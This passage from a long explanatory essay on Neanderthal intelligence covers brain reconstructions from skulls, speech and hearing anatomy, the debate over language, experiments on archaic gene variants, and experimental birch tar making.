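Kochiyama's team next warped the average endocast to match each fossil, using a computer to find the smoothest distortion that gave a good fit. The brain regions mapped inside the endocast stretched or shrank with it, as if they were drawn through a block of soft rubber that was squeezed into a Neanderthal skull. The team could then measure the volume of each region in the warped brain.

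The researchers checked the method on living people by predicting each person's brain surface from the endocast alone and comparing it with the scan. The predictions were off by 1.8 millimetres on average. When they predicted bonobo brains from chimpanzee brains and the reverse, the average error was 2.1 millimetres. Those two species separated well over a million years ago, earlier than Neanderthals and modern humans did.

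These checks are reassuring, but bonobo and chimpanzee brains are arranged similarly to each other, and the method assumes that Neanderthal brains were arranged like those of living people. If a Neanderthal brain region was larger than a living person's but didn't change the outline of the skull, the reconstruction would not show the difference.

Total brain volume did not differ significantly between the groups. The clearest difference was in the cerebellum, a structure under the back of the brain that coordinates movement and contributes to language and memory. The ratio of its volume to that of the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, averaged 0.127 (standard deviation 0.010) in Neanderthals, 0.135 (0.004) in early modern humans and 0.136 (0.005) in living people.

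Dividing the two volumes that Kochiyama and colleagues give for each skull shows how the individuals compare:

| Skull | Cerebrum (cc) | Cerebellum (cc) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amud 1 (Neanderthal) | 1,304 | 182 | 0.140 |
| La Ferrassie 1 (Neanderthal) | 1,268 | 166 | 0.131 |
| La Chapelle-aux-Saints 1 (Neanderthal) | 1,159 | 140 | 0.121 |
| Forbes' Quarry 1 (Neanderthal) | 912 | 106 | 0.116 |
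| Skhul 5 (modern human) | 1,053 | 146 | 0.139 |
| Mladeč 1 (modern human) | 1,205 | 165 | 0.137 |
| Qafzeh 9 (modern human) | 1,075 | 147 | 0.137 |
| Cro-Magnon 1 (modern human) | 1,208 | 156 | 0.129 |

Amud 1, a Neanderthal, has the highest ratio, and a second Neanderthal has a higher ratio than Cro-Magnon 1. The low Neanderthal average depends on La Chapelle-aux-Saints and Forbes' Quarry. These two are not fully independent, because the team used the Forbes' Quarry skull to fill in the damaged base of the La Chapelle skull. The team then used La Chapelle to fill gaps in the other Neanderthal skulls. The cerebellum sits on the base of the skull, so filling in a base from another skull could affect the ratio.

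Kochiyama's team examined the possible effects of a smaller cerebellum using cognitive test results from 1,095 living adults aged 22 to 36. After adjusting for head size, age and sex, they found that people with a larger cerebellum did slightly better on attention and inhibition (the ability to concentrate and to suppress a habitual response), mental flexibility, language, working memory and memory for events. These people were not significantly better on speed. The team concluded that the smaller cerebellum may have limited Neanderthals' language and working memory, made them less inventive and contributed to their replacement. They cited Mithen, as well as Wynn and Coolidge, in support.

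The reconstructions only partly match the proposal by Wynn and Coolidge, who suggested that a mutation altered networks at the front of the brain. The reconstructions showed no difference there. This does not refute the proposal, since a change in wiring need not alter the size of a region, but the support comes from another part of the brain.

The Qafzeh and Skhul skulls are a bigger problem for the team's conclusion. Both had the higher, modern ratio, but they belonged to early Levantine people whose tools matched those of Neanderthals. Any benefit from a relatively large cerebellum therefore took tens of thousands of years to make much difference to the archaeological record.

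The reconstructions also showed a smaller right half of the cerebellum in Neanderthals. That half connects mainly with the left side of the cerebrum, which does much of the brain's language processing. The team warned that pressure in the ground could have distorted the fossils, and said the result should be checked on more skulls.

### The same yardstick for living people

A difference between two sets of skulls is hard to interpret without knowing how much human populations differ from each other. In *Neanderthal brain and cognition reconsidered*, Schoenemann, Holloway and colleagues applied the same warping technique to brain scans of living people in the United States and China, and calculated the gap between the two national averages for each of 13 brain regions. In 9 of the 13, this gap was larger than the reported gap between Neanderthals and early modern humans.

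News reports disagree about the size of the samples of living people. Live Science's *Neanderthals' brains weren't to blame for their demise, new study suggests* gives 100 Han Chinese people and 100 Americans of European descent, while Bowkett (2026), in *Cavemen who died 40,000 years ago were just as smart as humans*, gives 200 of each. Either number is enough to estimate the averages fairly precisely. The fossils add far more uncertainty, because there are only four skulls in each group. If the fossil populations varied as much as living people do, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about half an SD in any one region, even between two identical populations. The gaps reported for Neanderthals are therefore more likely to be exaggerated than the gaps between the two living samples, which strengthens Schoenemann's point.

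The comparison implies nothing about ability in living populations, because the average volume of a brain region is a very poor guide to what a person can do. Schoenemann's argument depends on this. Researchers do not treat anatomical differences of this size between living peoples as evidence that one is more intelligent, so they should not treat similar differences as evidence that Neanderthals were less intelligent.

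One objection to this argument for consistency is that a count of 13 regions could hide one large difference among many small ones, and Kochiyama's case rests on a single region, the cerebellum. Live Science reports that one of the largest differences between Neanderthals and modern humans was in anatomy that correlates with attention and inhibition. Schoenemann replies that the correlations are so weak that the implied difference in ability would still be very small, at most 0.14 standard deviations by his team's estimate.

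Schoenemann also accepts that warping is an imperfect way to infer the inside of a brain, though he told Scientific American it is "possibly the best we'll get". This caution applies to his own conclusion too, since a poor method can miss a real difference as easily as it can produce a false one. Ogihara replied for the 2018 team that even a slight gap could matter over many generations, but that concerns the effect of the difference, not its size.

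### From a brain gap to a gap in ability

A rough calculation with Kochiyama's figures illustrates why a clear difference in anatomy predicts so little. The calculation is not a result from either team.

If a brain measure correlates with test scores, the predicted gap in scores between two groups is

predicted gap = correlation × brain gap in SDs.

A correlation of 1 would mean that the brain measure predicts the score exactly, and a correlation of 0 that it doesn't help predict the score. With a correlation of 0.13, someone whose brain measure is one SD above average would be expected to score only 0.13 SD above average, or about 2 points on an intelligence test.

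Kochiyama's strongest result, for attention and inhibition, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.13. (The team reports a t value of 4.27 with 1,090 degrees of freedom, and 4.27 / √(4.27² + 1,090) = 0.13.) The cerebellum therefore accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation in those scores. The living and Neanderthal ratios differ by 0.136 − 0.127 = 0.009. The living standard deviation is 0.005, so this is a large gap of 1.8 SD. But multiplying it by 0.13 gives a predicted gap in ability of about 0.23 SD, or three and a half points on a scale with an SD of 15.

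Either a smaller brain gap or a weaker correlation would explain Schoenemann's smaller figure of 0.14 SD. The brain gap would have to be about 1.1 SD if the correlation stayed at 0.13. If the gap stayed at 1.8 SD, the correlation would have to be 0.08, close to the 0.09 that Kochiyama's data imply for working memory. The illustration is also cruder than a proper estimate because it combines a gap in the ratio of cerebellum to cerebrum with a correlation for a slightly different measure, cerebellum volume adjusted for head size.

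The difference between 0.23 and 0.14 is well within the uncertainty. Without the Forbes' Quarry skull, the other three Neanderthals average 0.130, the brain gap falls to about 1.1 SD, and the predicted gap in ability falls from 0.23 to about 0.15 SD.

A randomly chosen modern human would outscore a randomly chosen Neanderthal about 54 percent of the time if the group averages differed by 0.14 SD, and about 56 percent of the time if they differed by 0.23 SD.

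The estimates of 0.14 and 0.23 SD are predictions from the size of brain regions, and they assume that the weak relation between size and ability in living people also held between the two ancient groups. If Neanderthal brains had different connections or matured at a different pace, the real gap could have been larger than either estimate, or Neanderthals could have had the advantage. The skulls remove one reason for believing in a marked gap, which was that Neanderthal brains looked so different. But they cannot rule out a marked gap whose cause did not affect the brain's shape.

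### Could Neanderthals speak?

Language is the ability that people most often deny to Neanderthals, and for decades the main evidence against it came from the throat. Philip Lieberman, a linguist, and Edmund Crelin, an anatomist, made this argument in *On the Speech of Neanderthal Man* (1971).

Speech begins as a buzz from the vocal cords, which are in the larynx, or voice box. The throat and mouth filter the buzz, and moving the tongue changes how they filter it. In newborn babies, as in most mammals, the larynx sits high and the tongue lies almost entirely in the mouth. As a child grows, the larynx moves down, and the back of the tongue forms the front wall of the throat. An adult therefore has two tubes of roughly equal length, one along the mouth and the other down the throat, and the tongue can narrow either one while widening the other. Lieberman argued that this arrangement makes the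 vowels in "see", "too" and "ma" possible. These vowels are easy to tell apart even when the speaker's tongue is slightly out of position.

Lieberman and Crelin thought that the base of the La Chapelle-aux-Saints skull resembled a newborn's, so they reconstructed the Neanderthal with a high larynx. When they modelled his vocal tract on a computer, it could not produce the vowels [a], [i] and [u]. Lieberman did not conclude that Neanderthals were mute. In later work he credited them with speech and some form of language, but thought that listeners would have misheard them more often than modern humans.

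The soft parts of the throat do not fossilise, so Lieberman and Crelin's conclusion depended on where they placed the larynx. They had also chosen the same damaged, elderly skeleton that had misled Boule. The anthropologist Dean Falk objected in 1975 that a Neanderthal built as they proposed would have had trouble swallowing. In the model that Louis-Jean Boë and colleagues presented in *The potential Neandertal vowel space was as large as that of modern humans* (2002), the height of the larynx made little difference to the range of vowels, because a speaker could compensate with the tongue and lips. Lieberman countered that the model gave Neanderthals a tongue they could not have had.

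Work on monkeys has since made the dispute less important. In *Monkey vocal tracts are speech-ready*, Tecumseh Fitch and colleagues (2016) took X-ray videos of macaques eating, calling and making faces, then calculated which sounds those shapes of the throat and mouth could produce. The range was wide enough for intelligible speech. Macaques don't talk because their brains cannot control their vocal tracts in the way speech requires. Since a macaque's vocal tract could produce intelligible speech, a Neanderthal's almost certainly could too, wherever its larynx was.

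The only throat bone that survives is the hyoid, a small horseshoe-shaped bone under the jaw that anchors the tongue and supports the larynx. Excavators at Kebara Cave in Israel found a complete one in 1983, with a Neanderthal skeleton about 60,000 years old. Baruch Arensburg and colleagues reported in *A Middle Palaeolithic human hyoid bone* (1989) that it was almost identical to a living person's. Critics pointed out that the shape of a hyoid does not show how high it sat in the neck. Ruggero D'Anastasio and colleagues later scanned the inside of the bone for *Micro-biomechanics of the Kebara 2 hyoid and its implications for speech in Neanderthals* (2013), and found that its internal structure resembled that of living people's hyoids. Because bone remodels in response to the forces on it, this suggests that the muscles pulled on it in similar ways. But swallowing and chewing also put force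 on the hyoid, so this is modest evidence for speech.

Talking requires a long, finely controlled outward breath, and the nerves for the chest muscles pass through a canal in the vertebrae. Ann MacLarnon and Gwen Hewitt found in 1999 that this canal was as wide in the chest region of Neanderthals as it is in living people, but narrow in *Homo ergaster*, a much earlier human. Mithen, quoted by Bowkett, thinks that Neanderthals' large noses would have made them sound more nasal than modern humans, and that their large chests would have let them speak louder and for longer on one breath.

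### What their ears could hear

Ears offer a more indirect test. Mercedes Conde-Valverde and colleagues (2021), in *Neanderthals and Homo sapiens had similar auditory and speech capacities*, made CT scans of Neanderthal skulls and measured the ear canal and the cavities of the middle ear, where three tiny bones carry vibrations inwards from the eardrum. They used the measurements in an engineering model to calculate how much sound energy gets through at each pitch. They did the same for living people and for roughly 430,000-year-old fossils of early Neanderthal relatives from the Sima de los Huesos in Spain.

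The key measure is the occupied bandwidth, the range of pitches over which the ear passes sound well. A wider range lets listeners distinguish more sounds, so speakers can convey more information in the same time. Neanderthals had a bandwidth similar to that of living people and wider than that of the Sima fossils. Most of the extra range was at higher pitches, which carry much of the energy in consonants such as "t", "k" and "s".

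Hearing these sounds does not require language. In 1975, Patricia Kuhl and James Miller trained chinchillas to tell "da" from "ta", and the animals put the boundary between the two sounds in about the same place as English speakers do. The comparison with the Sima fossils is more informative, because it suggests that hearing changed in the Neanderthal lineage in a direction that would help with speech. Vocal communication is a plausible reason for the change, but the ear may also have altered as a side effect of changes in the rest of the skull.

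### The dispute over full language

Few researchers now think Neanderthals could not produce or hear speech. Researchers still disagree about whether Neanderthals had full language, with a large learned vocabulary and a grammar that combines words into an unlimited number of sentences.

In *On the antiquity of language*, Dan Dediu and Stephen Levinson (2013) argue that Neanderthals had language, and that something close to its modern form already existed in their last common ancestor with modern humans, about half a million years ago. They combine the anatomy with Neanderthal skills that would be hard to teach without talking, evidence of interbreeding, and the discovery that Neanderthals shared the human version of the FOXP2 gene. None of these settles the matter alone, but they think it unlikely that two such similar peoples would have differed in something so central. They see language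 as the product of a long accumulation of small biological and cultural changes.

Marc Hauser, Charles Yang, Robert Berwick, Tattersall, Noam Chomsky and colleagues reject this kind of inference in *The mystery of language evolution* (2014). They define language as a mental operation that builds phrases inside phrases, as in "the hunter who saw the hare that the fox had chased". Speech is only one way to express those phrases, and signing is another. On this definition, a hyoid or an ear canal is evidence about speech but has almost no bearing on language. They also find no direct trace of the operation in fossils or genes. The only evidence they trust is clearly symbolic objects, which become common late and mostly with modern humans.

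The two sides disagree partly because they define language differently. One side treats it as a set of abilities that includes fine control of the voice, quick hearing and a knack for learning words. Neanderthals had several of these, so on this definition it is reasonable to suspect that they had the rest. If language is instead a single operation, as the other side holds, the same fossils are very weak evidence that Neanderthals had it. Hauser and colleagues are right that bones can't show whether a species had grammar. But that also means fossils can't show that Neanderthals lacked the operation. To argue that they did, Hauser and colleagues have to rely on the scarcity of symbolic objects, and early modern humans left few of those as well.

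Dediu and Levinson's argument from interbreeding is somewhat stronger than their argument from anatomy. Children with a Neanderthal parent grew up among modern humans and had children, often enough that Neanderthal DNA survives in billions of people. Being unable to learn the group's language would have been a severe handicap. But a child might have inherited enough of the capacity for language from a modern human parent to manage, so the argument counts more against a large difference in that capacity than against a small one.

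## Gene differences and experiments on them

Skulls preserve the outline of a brain but not its wiring. Genes influence both, and geneticists have read the DNA of several Neanderthals in enough detail to compare it letter by letter with living people's DNA. Nobody can tell from a genome alone how well its owner could think, but researchers can find where the two groups' DNA differs and test what some of the differences do.

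### A list of about a hundred changes

To find genetic changes that arose in modern humans, geneticists compare the genomes of Neanderthals, apes and many living people. They look for positions where Neanderthals and apes share one DNA letter and nearly all living people have another. The letter at such a position probably changed in the modern human line after it split from the Neanderthal line, and the new version then spread to almost everyone. The older version is called the archaic variant.

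Mora-Bermúdez and Huttner (2022), in *What Are the Human-Specific Aspects of Neocortex Development?*, count just under 100 changes of this kind that alter a protein. Each replaces a single amino acid, a building block of proteins. This is a small number compared with the roughly 20,000 human genes that code for proteins. The same comparison gives around 30,000 changes in the rest of the genome. Some of those affect when and where a gene is active, and together they may matter more. However, their effects are harder to test, and most experiments so far have dealt with proteins.

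Neanderthals also acquired new mutations after the two lineages split, but experiments on a list of modern human changes don't test them. If one of these mutations had improved Neanderthal memory, the experiments would not detect it.

The list has also shrunk as geneticists have looked at more people. Molz, Lana Alberro and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effects of archaic protein-altering variants in living human adults*, looked for exceptions to 37 of the changes that researchers had believed every living person carried. They searched the protein-coding DNA of about 455,000 volunteers in UK Biobank, a British research database that also holds health records and, for some volunteers, brain scans. They found carriers of the archaic variant at 17 of the 37 positions, 103 people in all. The older lists had relied too heavily on European genomes. Only about 1.5 percent of the volunteers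 had mainly African or East Asian ancestry, yet each of these groups included nearly as many carriers as the European majority.

Researchers test the changes mainly in organoids and mice. An organoid is a ball of brain tissue, usually a few millimetres across, that grows from human stem cells and goes through some early steps of brain development. Researchers can first edit the stem cells with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to turn a gene back into its archaic variant. Mice tend to have the same amino acid as Neanderthals at these positions, so researchers usually give them the modern human one and compare them with their unedited littermates.

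Organoids and mice can both be used to isolate the effect of one genetic change, but neither is a close model of a Neanderthal. An organoid has no behaviour to observe, and a mouse differs from any human in thousands of other genes.

### FOXP2

FOXP2, the gene that once seemed most likely to explain language, is not on the list. People with a damaged copy of the gene have severe trouble speaking, and the human version of its protein differs from the chimpanzee version by two amino acids. Early estimates suggested the two changes were recent enough to fit Klein's theory.

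But Neanderthals shared both changes, and so did Denisovans, an Asian sister group of Neanderthals known mainly from DNA, so the changes must be older than the split between modern humans and Neanderthals. Larger and more varied samples of living people also showed no sign that natural selection had recently favoured the gene, according to the introduction to *A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications* (Tajima, Vargas and colleagues, 2025).

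Mice with the two human amino acids in FOXP2 call somewhat differently from other mice, although one study found hardly any difference in adults. Neanderthals had the same two amino acids, so if these helped human ancestors to speak, they would have helped Neanderthals too. This only slightly supports the view that Neanderthals had language, because speech depends on many genes and the DNA that controls FOXP2 could still have differed.

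### TKTL1 and its living carriers

No gene on the list has attracted larger claims than TKTL1. Anneline Pinson and colleagues reported in 2022 that its modern version, which differs from the Neanderthal one by a single amino acid, leads to more basal radial glia. These are cells in the fetal brain that multiply and produce neurons for the neocortex. The team compared the two versions in animal embryos and in organoids, and found more of these cells with the modern version in both. When they disrupted TKTL1 in human fetal brain tissue, the number of basal radial glia fell. They suggested that the change helped enlarge the frontal lobe.

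One reason for caution from the start was that organoids poorly reproduce the layer of the developing brain that contains basal radial glia, a limitation Mora-Bermúdez and Huttner note in their general discussion of the method. The 2018 brain reconstructions had also shown no difference in the frontal regions, though they could not show the number of neurons. Other geneticists noticed that some living people have the archaic variant.

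Molz and colleagues searched UK Biobank for people with the archaic variant and found 62. By their counts, about 1 in 460 volunteers with mainly African ancestry carried it, compared with about 1 in 26,000 with mainly European ancestry. This pattern suggests that the variant never completely died out among modern humans in Africa, and that most carriers did not inherit it from Neanderthals.

TKTL1 is on the X chromosome, and men have only one X chromosome, so the 16 male carriers had no modern copy of the gene to make up for the archaic one. One woman also had no modern copy because she had inherited the archaic variant from both parents. The other 45 women had one copy of each.

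Five unrelated carriers, four of them men, had brain scans. The team measured the surface area and thickness of their frontal lobes and compared them with those of 2,145 people without the variant. The carriers' values lay mostly within the middle half of the normal range. The team also compared the education of 30 carriers with that of 600 similar people. Four of the nine male carriers had a college or university degree, a slightly lower share than among the men without the variant.

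### What five scans and nine men can exclude

These samples are very small, but they could still reveal a large effect. The average of five randomly chosen people will usually fall within about 0.9 standard deviations (SD) of their group's true average (1.96/√5). If archaic TKTL1 reduced the frontal lobe by two or three SDs, five scans would almost certainly show it, but they could easily miss a reduction of half an SD. Researchers would need scans of about 200 carriers to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 SD.

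The same method works for the degrees. Suppose half of all comparable men have a degree, and getting one depends on a mix of abilities and circumstances that follows a bell curve. The table shows how often at least four of nine carriers would have a degree if the archaic variant lowered their average on that mix. The figures are illustrative and do not come from Molz's team.

| Fall in the carriers' average | Share expected to have degrees | Chance of at least four in nine |
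|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 SD | 31% | 29% |
| 1 SD | 16% | 4% |
| 2 SD | 2% | less than 0.01% |

A fall of 2 SDs is ruled out, a fall of 1 SD is unlikely, and a fall of half an SD is quite possible. Getting a degree depends only partly on ability, so the fall in ability could be larger than the table suggests. UK Biobank also relies on volunteers, and people with serious impairments are less likely to volunteer.

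Molz and colleagues similarly argue that the experiments on TKTL1 implied an effect large enough to show even in a few people, and that no such effect appeared. They do not claim to have ruled out a modest effect. The developing brain may also compensate for a shortage of basal radial glia at one stage by producing more neurons at another. In that case, the laboratory result would be correct but would predict little about adults.

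Results were similar in a larger group of carriers for another gene, SSH2, which may affect how neurons grow their branches. Nineteen unrelated people with its archaic variant showed nothing unusual in height, health, mood or education. Even with 19 carriers, the team could reliably detect only effects of about 0.58 SD or more. The ability gap estimated from the cerebellum in the last section was 0.14 to 0.23 SD, and if dozens of genes contributed to it, each gene's effect would be far too small for this method to detect.

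### NOVA1 and the calls of mice

NOVA1 is a protein that helps neurons splice RNA, the working copy of a gene. Splicing cuts out pieces of the RNA and joins the rest, and a cell can make several proteins from one gene by cutting out different pieces. Almost everyone alive has the modern version of NOVA1. Tajima and colleagues found only six exceptions in a database of 650,058 human sequences.

In 2021 Cleber Trujillo and colleagues grew organoids with the archaic variant. The neurons in these organoids matured faster than those with the modern version and formed connections that fired at a higher rate, according to Akst in *Gene-Edited Organoids Explore Neanderthal Brain Function*. CARTA's *Neanderthalizing brain organoids* (2026), a talk abstract that still presents the findings as sound, reports that the organoids also had a more complex surface.

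Another group made the same change in different stem cells and did not see these effects. The first result may have come from a fault in the editing. When CRISPR cuts a chromosome, the cell sometimes loses the surrounding stretch of DNA. A routine check of the edited position then detects only the copy on the other chromosome, so a cell with one edited copy and one missing copy looks as if both copies had the edit. Losing a copy of NOVA1 has serious effects. One patient who lacked a copy had delayed language, learning disabilities and hyperactivity. Organoids with a missing copy would therefore differ from normal ones even if the archaic variant had no effect.

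Tajima's team gave the modern human version of the gene to mice instead of using organoids. The mice grew normally, and the altered protein attached to RNA just as well as the original. But it changed the splicing of certain genes, some of them involved in making sounds, and the edited mice called differently from their littermates as pups and as adults. The team suggests that the change may have contributed to spoken language.

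The mouse experiment is good evidence that this one amino acid has an effect in a living brain, but much weaker evidence that it affects language. Mouse calls are mostly inborn, while speech has to be learned, and a different call is not obviously a better one. The most direct test would be to study the speech of living people with the archaic variant, but UK Biobank does not record speech or language ability, as Molz and colleagues note, and hardly any carriers are known.

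Tajima's team also looked for signs that natural selection had favoured the modern version. Their best estimate is an advantage of about 0.08 percent per generation, and a result this strong would have a 1.9 percent probability if there had been no selection. If selection did occur, the change was either useful or next to one that was. It could have been useful for something other than speech.

### A slower and more careful cell division

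The best-supported laboratory difference between the archaic and modern versions of these genes is in how brain cells divide. Before a cell splits, it goes through a stage called metaphase, in which its chromosomes line up in the middle and division pauses until each is attached to the fibres that will pull the copies apart. In organoids, human stem cells of the developing neocortex spend about 50 percent longer in metaphase than those of chimpanzees.

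Mora-Bermúdez, Kanis and colleagues (2022), in *Longer metaphase and fewer chromosome segregation errors in modern human than Neanderthal brain development*, tested six modern human changes in three proteins that take part in this step. Mice with all six had a longer metaphase. By editing the genes separately, the team traced the effect to three changes in two of the proteins, KIF18a and KNL1, which lengthened metaphase in mice from 4.6 to 5.8 minutes. When they restored the archaic variants in human organoids, metaphase shortened from 9.2 to 7.0 minutes. Because CRISPR can delete a gene copy unnoticed, they also checked that each edited cell line still had both copies.

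The effect is hard to dismiss because it appears in mice and reverses in human tissue. It also implies that most of the difference from chimpanzees arose after modern humans split from Neanderthals.

A longer metaphase should lead to fewer mistakes, but the evidence for this is weaker. The team counted divisions in which a chromosome lagged behind. With the archaic variants, this happened in 7 of 323 divisions in mice and 9 of 389 in organoids. With the modern versions of KIF18a and KNL1, it happened in 4 of 358 and 4 of 410. The rate roughly halves in both cases, but there were only 24 faulty divisions in total. If the two versions were equally accurate, chance would still produce a difference this large in the combined figures about one time in fifteen.

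If Neanderthals did have more of these errors, some of their early brain cells would have died or passed on the wrong number of chromosomes to the neurons they produced. No one knows whether that would have affected thought. The adult mice with the modern versions had the same neocortex shape and thickness as other mice, and the same numbers of neurons in the layers the team examined. Molz and colleagues also found six living people with an archaic KNL1 variant, but each had a modern copy too, and the team did not study their abilities.

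### ADSL and thirsty mice

An enzyme called ADSL helps cells make purines, which they need for DNA and for storing energy. The modern human version differs from the archaic one by a single amino acid, which makes the enzyme less stable. *The activity and expression of adenylosuccinate lyase were reduced during modern human evolution* (Ju, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports only one case of the archaic variant among 1.6 million present-day genomes.

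Ju's team gave mice the modern human change and kept them in groups with ordinary littermates. All the mice learned equally quickly to get water by poking their noses into devices in the corners of the cage. The team then limited water to a few hours each night, announced by lights and a sound. When water was available for three hours, the edited females made 1.8 times as many of the first five visits as the unedited females. When only one corner supplied water, they made 2.8 times as many of the first 20 visits. Edited males did no better than unedited males.

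The edited females were no faster or stronger than the others, and they did not win more often in a test where two mice meet in a narrow tube and one has to back out. They were quicker to reach water when it was scarce, but they had not learned the task any faster. The experiment does not show a gain in intelligence, and Ju and colleagues warn that the result does not translate directly to people.

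Their human data point slightly the other way. Nearly everyone now carries at least one copy of a second group of changes, which lowers the amount of the enzyme further, and lower ADSL activity raises the level of S-Ado in the fluid around the brain. Among living people, genetic variants linked to more S-Ado tend to be linked to slightly lower intelligence test scores (a genetic correlation of −0.13). Taken at face value, the modern changes would have made people a little less clever. The correlation is too weak and too indirect to establish that, but it is a reason not to assume that every change that spread among modern humans improved their thinking.

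Ju's team nevertheless found evidence that selection had favoured the changes. The benefit may have involved behaviour, or the liver, where the enzyme is also scarce.

### DAAM1 and the effect of the rest of the genome

In all these experiments, researchers put one variant into a genome it did not come from. A study by Hugo Zeberg and Svante Pääbo (*PNAS*, November 2026) shows how misleading that can be. They studied a variant that living people inherited from Neanderthals, so they could measure its effect in thousands of human brains.

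Geneticists already knew of four variants that affect the size of the occipital lobe. Starr (2026), in *A Gene Inherited From Neanderthals Is Still Shaping Human Brains*, explains how Zeberg and Pääbo checked where each came from. Three occur in sub-Saharan Africa, where people have little Neanderthal ancestry. The fourth, a deletion of four DNA letters near the gene DAAM1, is absent there. All five Neanderthals with well-preserved genomes had the deletion, but neither of the two Denisovans did.

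Interbreeding explains the gap that modern humans share with Neanderthals far better than inheritance from a common ancestor does. Chromosomes exchange pieces in every generation, so the stretch of DNA inherited along with a variant tends to get shorter over time. The stretch around this gap is about 59,700 letters long. *Four missing letters of Neanderthal DNA* (Anthropology & Primatology, 2026) gives the probability that so long a stretch survived from the common ancestor as about 1.2 in 100,000.

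In living people, each copy of the variant is associated with an occipital lobe about 0.85 cubic centimetres smaller. Neanderthals had large occipital lobes, the opposite of what one would guess from this association alone.

Pääbo's explanation in National Geographic is that many variants affect the occipital lobe and their effects add up. A tall man can carry a variant that reduces height if he has enough others that increase it. Similarly, the DAAM1 variant may have slightly reduced the size of Neanderthals' occipital lobes while other variants increased it.

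Schoenemann suggests another possibility in *尼安德特人的大脑基因可能降低精神分裂症风险*, a Chinese news article by 李 (2026). The variant may work differently in living people because it interacts with modern versions of other genes. That would be a deeper problem, because even this one variant's effect in Neanderthals would be unknown. If the effects of variants simply added up, the measurement in living people would also be correct for Neanderthals, and researchers would only need to add the effects of the remaining variants.

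Results for many variants combined fit the additive explanation fairly well. Gregory, Kippenhan and colleagues (2017), in *Neanderthal-Derived Genetic Variation Shapes Modern Human Cranium and Brain*, found that living people with more Neanderthal DNA tend to have skulls slightly more like a Neanderthal's, especially at the back and sides. So the variants' combined effect is in the expected direction, even though the effect of the one near DAAM1 is not. These results do not rule out interactions, because no living person has more than a few percent of their DNA from Neanderthals.

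The problem affects the evidence on both sides. The ordinary brains of people who carry archaic TKTL1 do not prove that it was harmless in Neanderthals, because the rest of these people's genome is modern. John Blangero's low opinion of Neanderthal ability has the same weakness, because it rests on the effects of Neanderthal variants in living people. His sample is also biased, because the variants that worked worst in modern humans have largely disappeared. Their loss would make Neanderthals look better than they were, while poor interaction between the remaining variants and modern genes would make them look worse, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

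The DAAM1 variant has no measurable link with intelligence. Anthropology & Primatology reports a weak association with education, of at most 13 fewer days of schooling per copy, that could easily be due to chance. The variant's clearest effect outside brain anatomy is to make people with two copies almost 10 percent less likely to develop schizophrenia. A Neanderthal variant can evidently change the size of a brain region without noticeably affecting intelligence.

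### Regions without Neanderthal DNA

A child of a Neanderthal and a modern human had one complete set of chromosomes from each. Over later generations the Neanderthal chromosomes broke into fragments, and different people today carry different ones. Yet some long stretches of the genome, which geneticists call deserts, contain almost no Neanderthal DNA in anyone. One of the largest, on chromosome 7, includes FOXP2, a gene involved in speech and language. This does not by itself show that natural selection removed Neanderthal genes because they were worse for language or thought.

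Selection probably did remove Neanderthal DNA from many of these places. *Effects of introgressed Neanderthal alleles on present-day brain morphology*, an analysis of 370 measurements from brain scans of nearly 40,000 people, found that the deserts contain more DNA that affects brain anatomy than expected. Of the rarer Neanderthal variants that survive, fewer than expected had a detectable effect on the brain. Variants that altered the brain therefore seem to have been more likely to disappear.

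But a desert can form for reasons unrelated to cognition. Neanderthal DNA first entered modern human populations in very long pieces, so the loss of one harmful variant could also remove hundreds of neighbouring variants. Any of many genes could have caused the chromosome 7 desert, and the FOXP2 protein is an unlikely cause because it is the same in both groups. The X chromosome also has unusually little Neanderthal DNA, so many geneticists suspect that some Neanderthal DNA reduced the fertility of men with mixed ancestry.

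Neanderthals' small numbers provide another explanation. Selection is weak in small populations, so slightly harmful mutations of every kind build up by chance. Kelley Harris and Rasmus Nielsen estimated in 2016 that the average Neanderthal carried enough of them to have at least 40 percent lower fitness (success in surviving and leaving children) than the average modern human. When these mutations entered the larger modern human population, selection could remove them more effectively, whether they affected digestion, immunity or memory.

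Scientific American's *How Neandertal DNA May Affect the Way We Think* points out that some Neanderthal DNA also remains in and around genes that are active in the brain. Selection therefore did not remove it from all brain genes. Where it did disappear, the Neanderthal version of a gene may have worked well in Neanderthals and caused problems only in combination with modern human genes.

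## Glue, string, spears and stone tools

Tools are evidence of what Neanderthals did, while skulls and genes at most suggest what they might have been able to do. However, archaeologists often disagree about how difficult an ancient craft was. Birch tar, a black glue that Neanderthals used on stone tools, is the best-studied case because researchers have repeatedly made it with Stone Age materials.

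### How bark becomes glue

Pines ooze sticky resin, so anyone who touches one may think of glue, but birches produce no such resin. To get glue from a birch, someone has to heat the bark until its large molecules break into smaller ones, which escape as vapour or liquid and thicken into tar as they cool. This process, called dry distillation, can begin at 250 to 300°C and still works above 500°C. Keeping air away from the bark helps, because oxygen can burn the tar before it can be collected.

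Koch and Schmidt (2022), in *A new method for birch tar making*, count only five pieces of Neanderthal tar. Two are on flint flakes from Campitello Quarry in Italy and date from about 200,000 years ago, when Neanderthals were the only people in Europe. Two are lumps from Königsaue in Germany, between 80,000 and 45,000 years old. The fifth is on a flake from the Dutch North Sea. Blackish residues on stone tools from Germany's Inde Valley, about 120,000 years old, may also be tar, but nobody has confirmed this chemically.

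Archaeologists used to think that making tar from bark required keeping most of the air out and holding the bark between 340 and 370°C, which would have been an impressive achievement without pots or thermometers.

### Three methods without a pot

Kozowyk, Soressi and colleagues (2017), in *Experimental methods for the Palaeolithic dry distillation of birch bark*, tried three methods between 5 and 11 times each:

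- For the ash mound, they tied bark into a tight roll and buried it in embers and ash. Afterwards they unrolled it and scraped tar off the layers. The best yield was about 1 gram per 100 grams of bark.
- For the pit roll, they stood a roll of bark in a hole 8 centimetres deep, with a small bark cup underneath, and heaped embers on top. Some tar dripped into the cup and some stayed between the layers. The best yield was 2.4 grams.
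- For the raised structure, they put a bark cup in a pit and laid green willow sticks across the top. Pebbles and a bigger roll of bark went on the sticks. They sealed everything under wet earth and kept a fire burning around the mound for several hours. The best yield was 9.6 grams, and one attempt produced 15.7 grams of tar in all.

None of these methods needed precise temperature control. The fire around the raised structure reached 900°C, but the earth kept the bark at about 450°C or less, and the cup stayed below 150°C. Tar could form at any temperature between those two.

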